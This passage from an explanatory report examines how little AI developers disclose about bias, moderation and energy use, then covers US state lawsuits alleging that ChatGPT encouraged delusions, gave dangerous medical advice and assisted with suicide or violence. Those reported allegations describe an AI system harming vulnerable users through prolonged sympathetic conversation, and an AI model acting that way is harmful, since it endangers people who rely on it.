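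Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly than developers did. But they could not fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its training data came from, what it paid for moderation work, and how much computing a model used. In interviews, developers indicated that disclosing this information was often a low priority unless it helped win customers or satisfied a regulator.

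Companies may have kept running these tests without publishing the results, so the decline in reporting does not show that they tested less. The study also can't be combined with DeepMind's 2023 survey to measure a trend, because that survey classified evaluations by layer and included academic work. The decline is still significant because it happened while the ethics side of the debate was asking for more information on these subjects. OpenAI's recent publications on incidents and agents in real use disclose much that companies kept private in 2023, but they mostly concern whether models stay under control. Companies have disclosed more about the harms their own safety teams study than about discrimination or energy use.

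### The lawsuits by US states

Courts may obtain information that companies do not volunteer. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

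The allegations don't show how often ChatGPT harms people. More than a billion people use AI, so some will have terrible experiences that would have happened anyway, and a court will have to decide what the chatbot contributed in each case. But OpenAI's 2025 account of its own review process gives reason to worry about the kinds of harm alleged. The safety tests that could block a launch at the time mostly covered malicious use, while many of the people in these complaints had no wish to harm anyone else. Checking a single answer about suicide also reveals little about how months of sympathetic conversation might affect someone who is already unwell.

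On October 30, OpenAI published a community safety report and announced new protections for teenagers. Such protections depend on the product recognizing teenagers, including those who have lied about their age, so evaluators would have to test the accounts and age checks along with the model.
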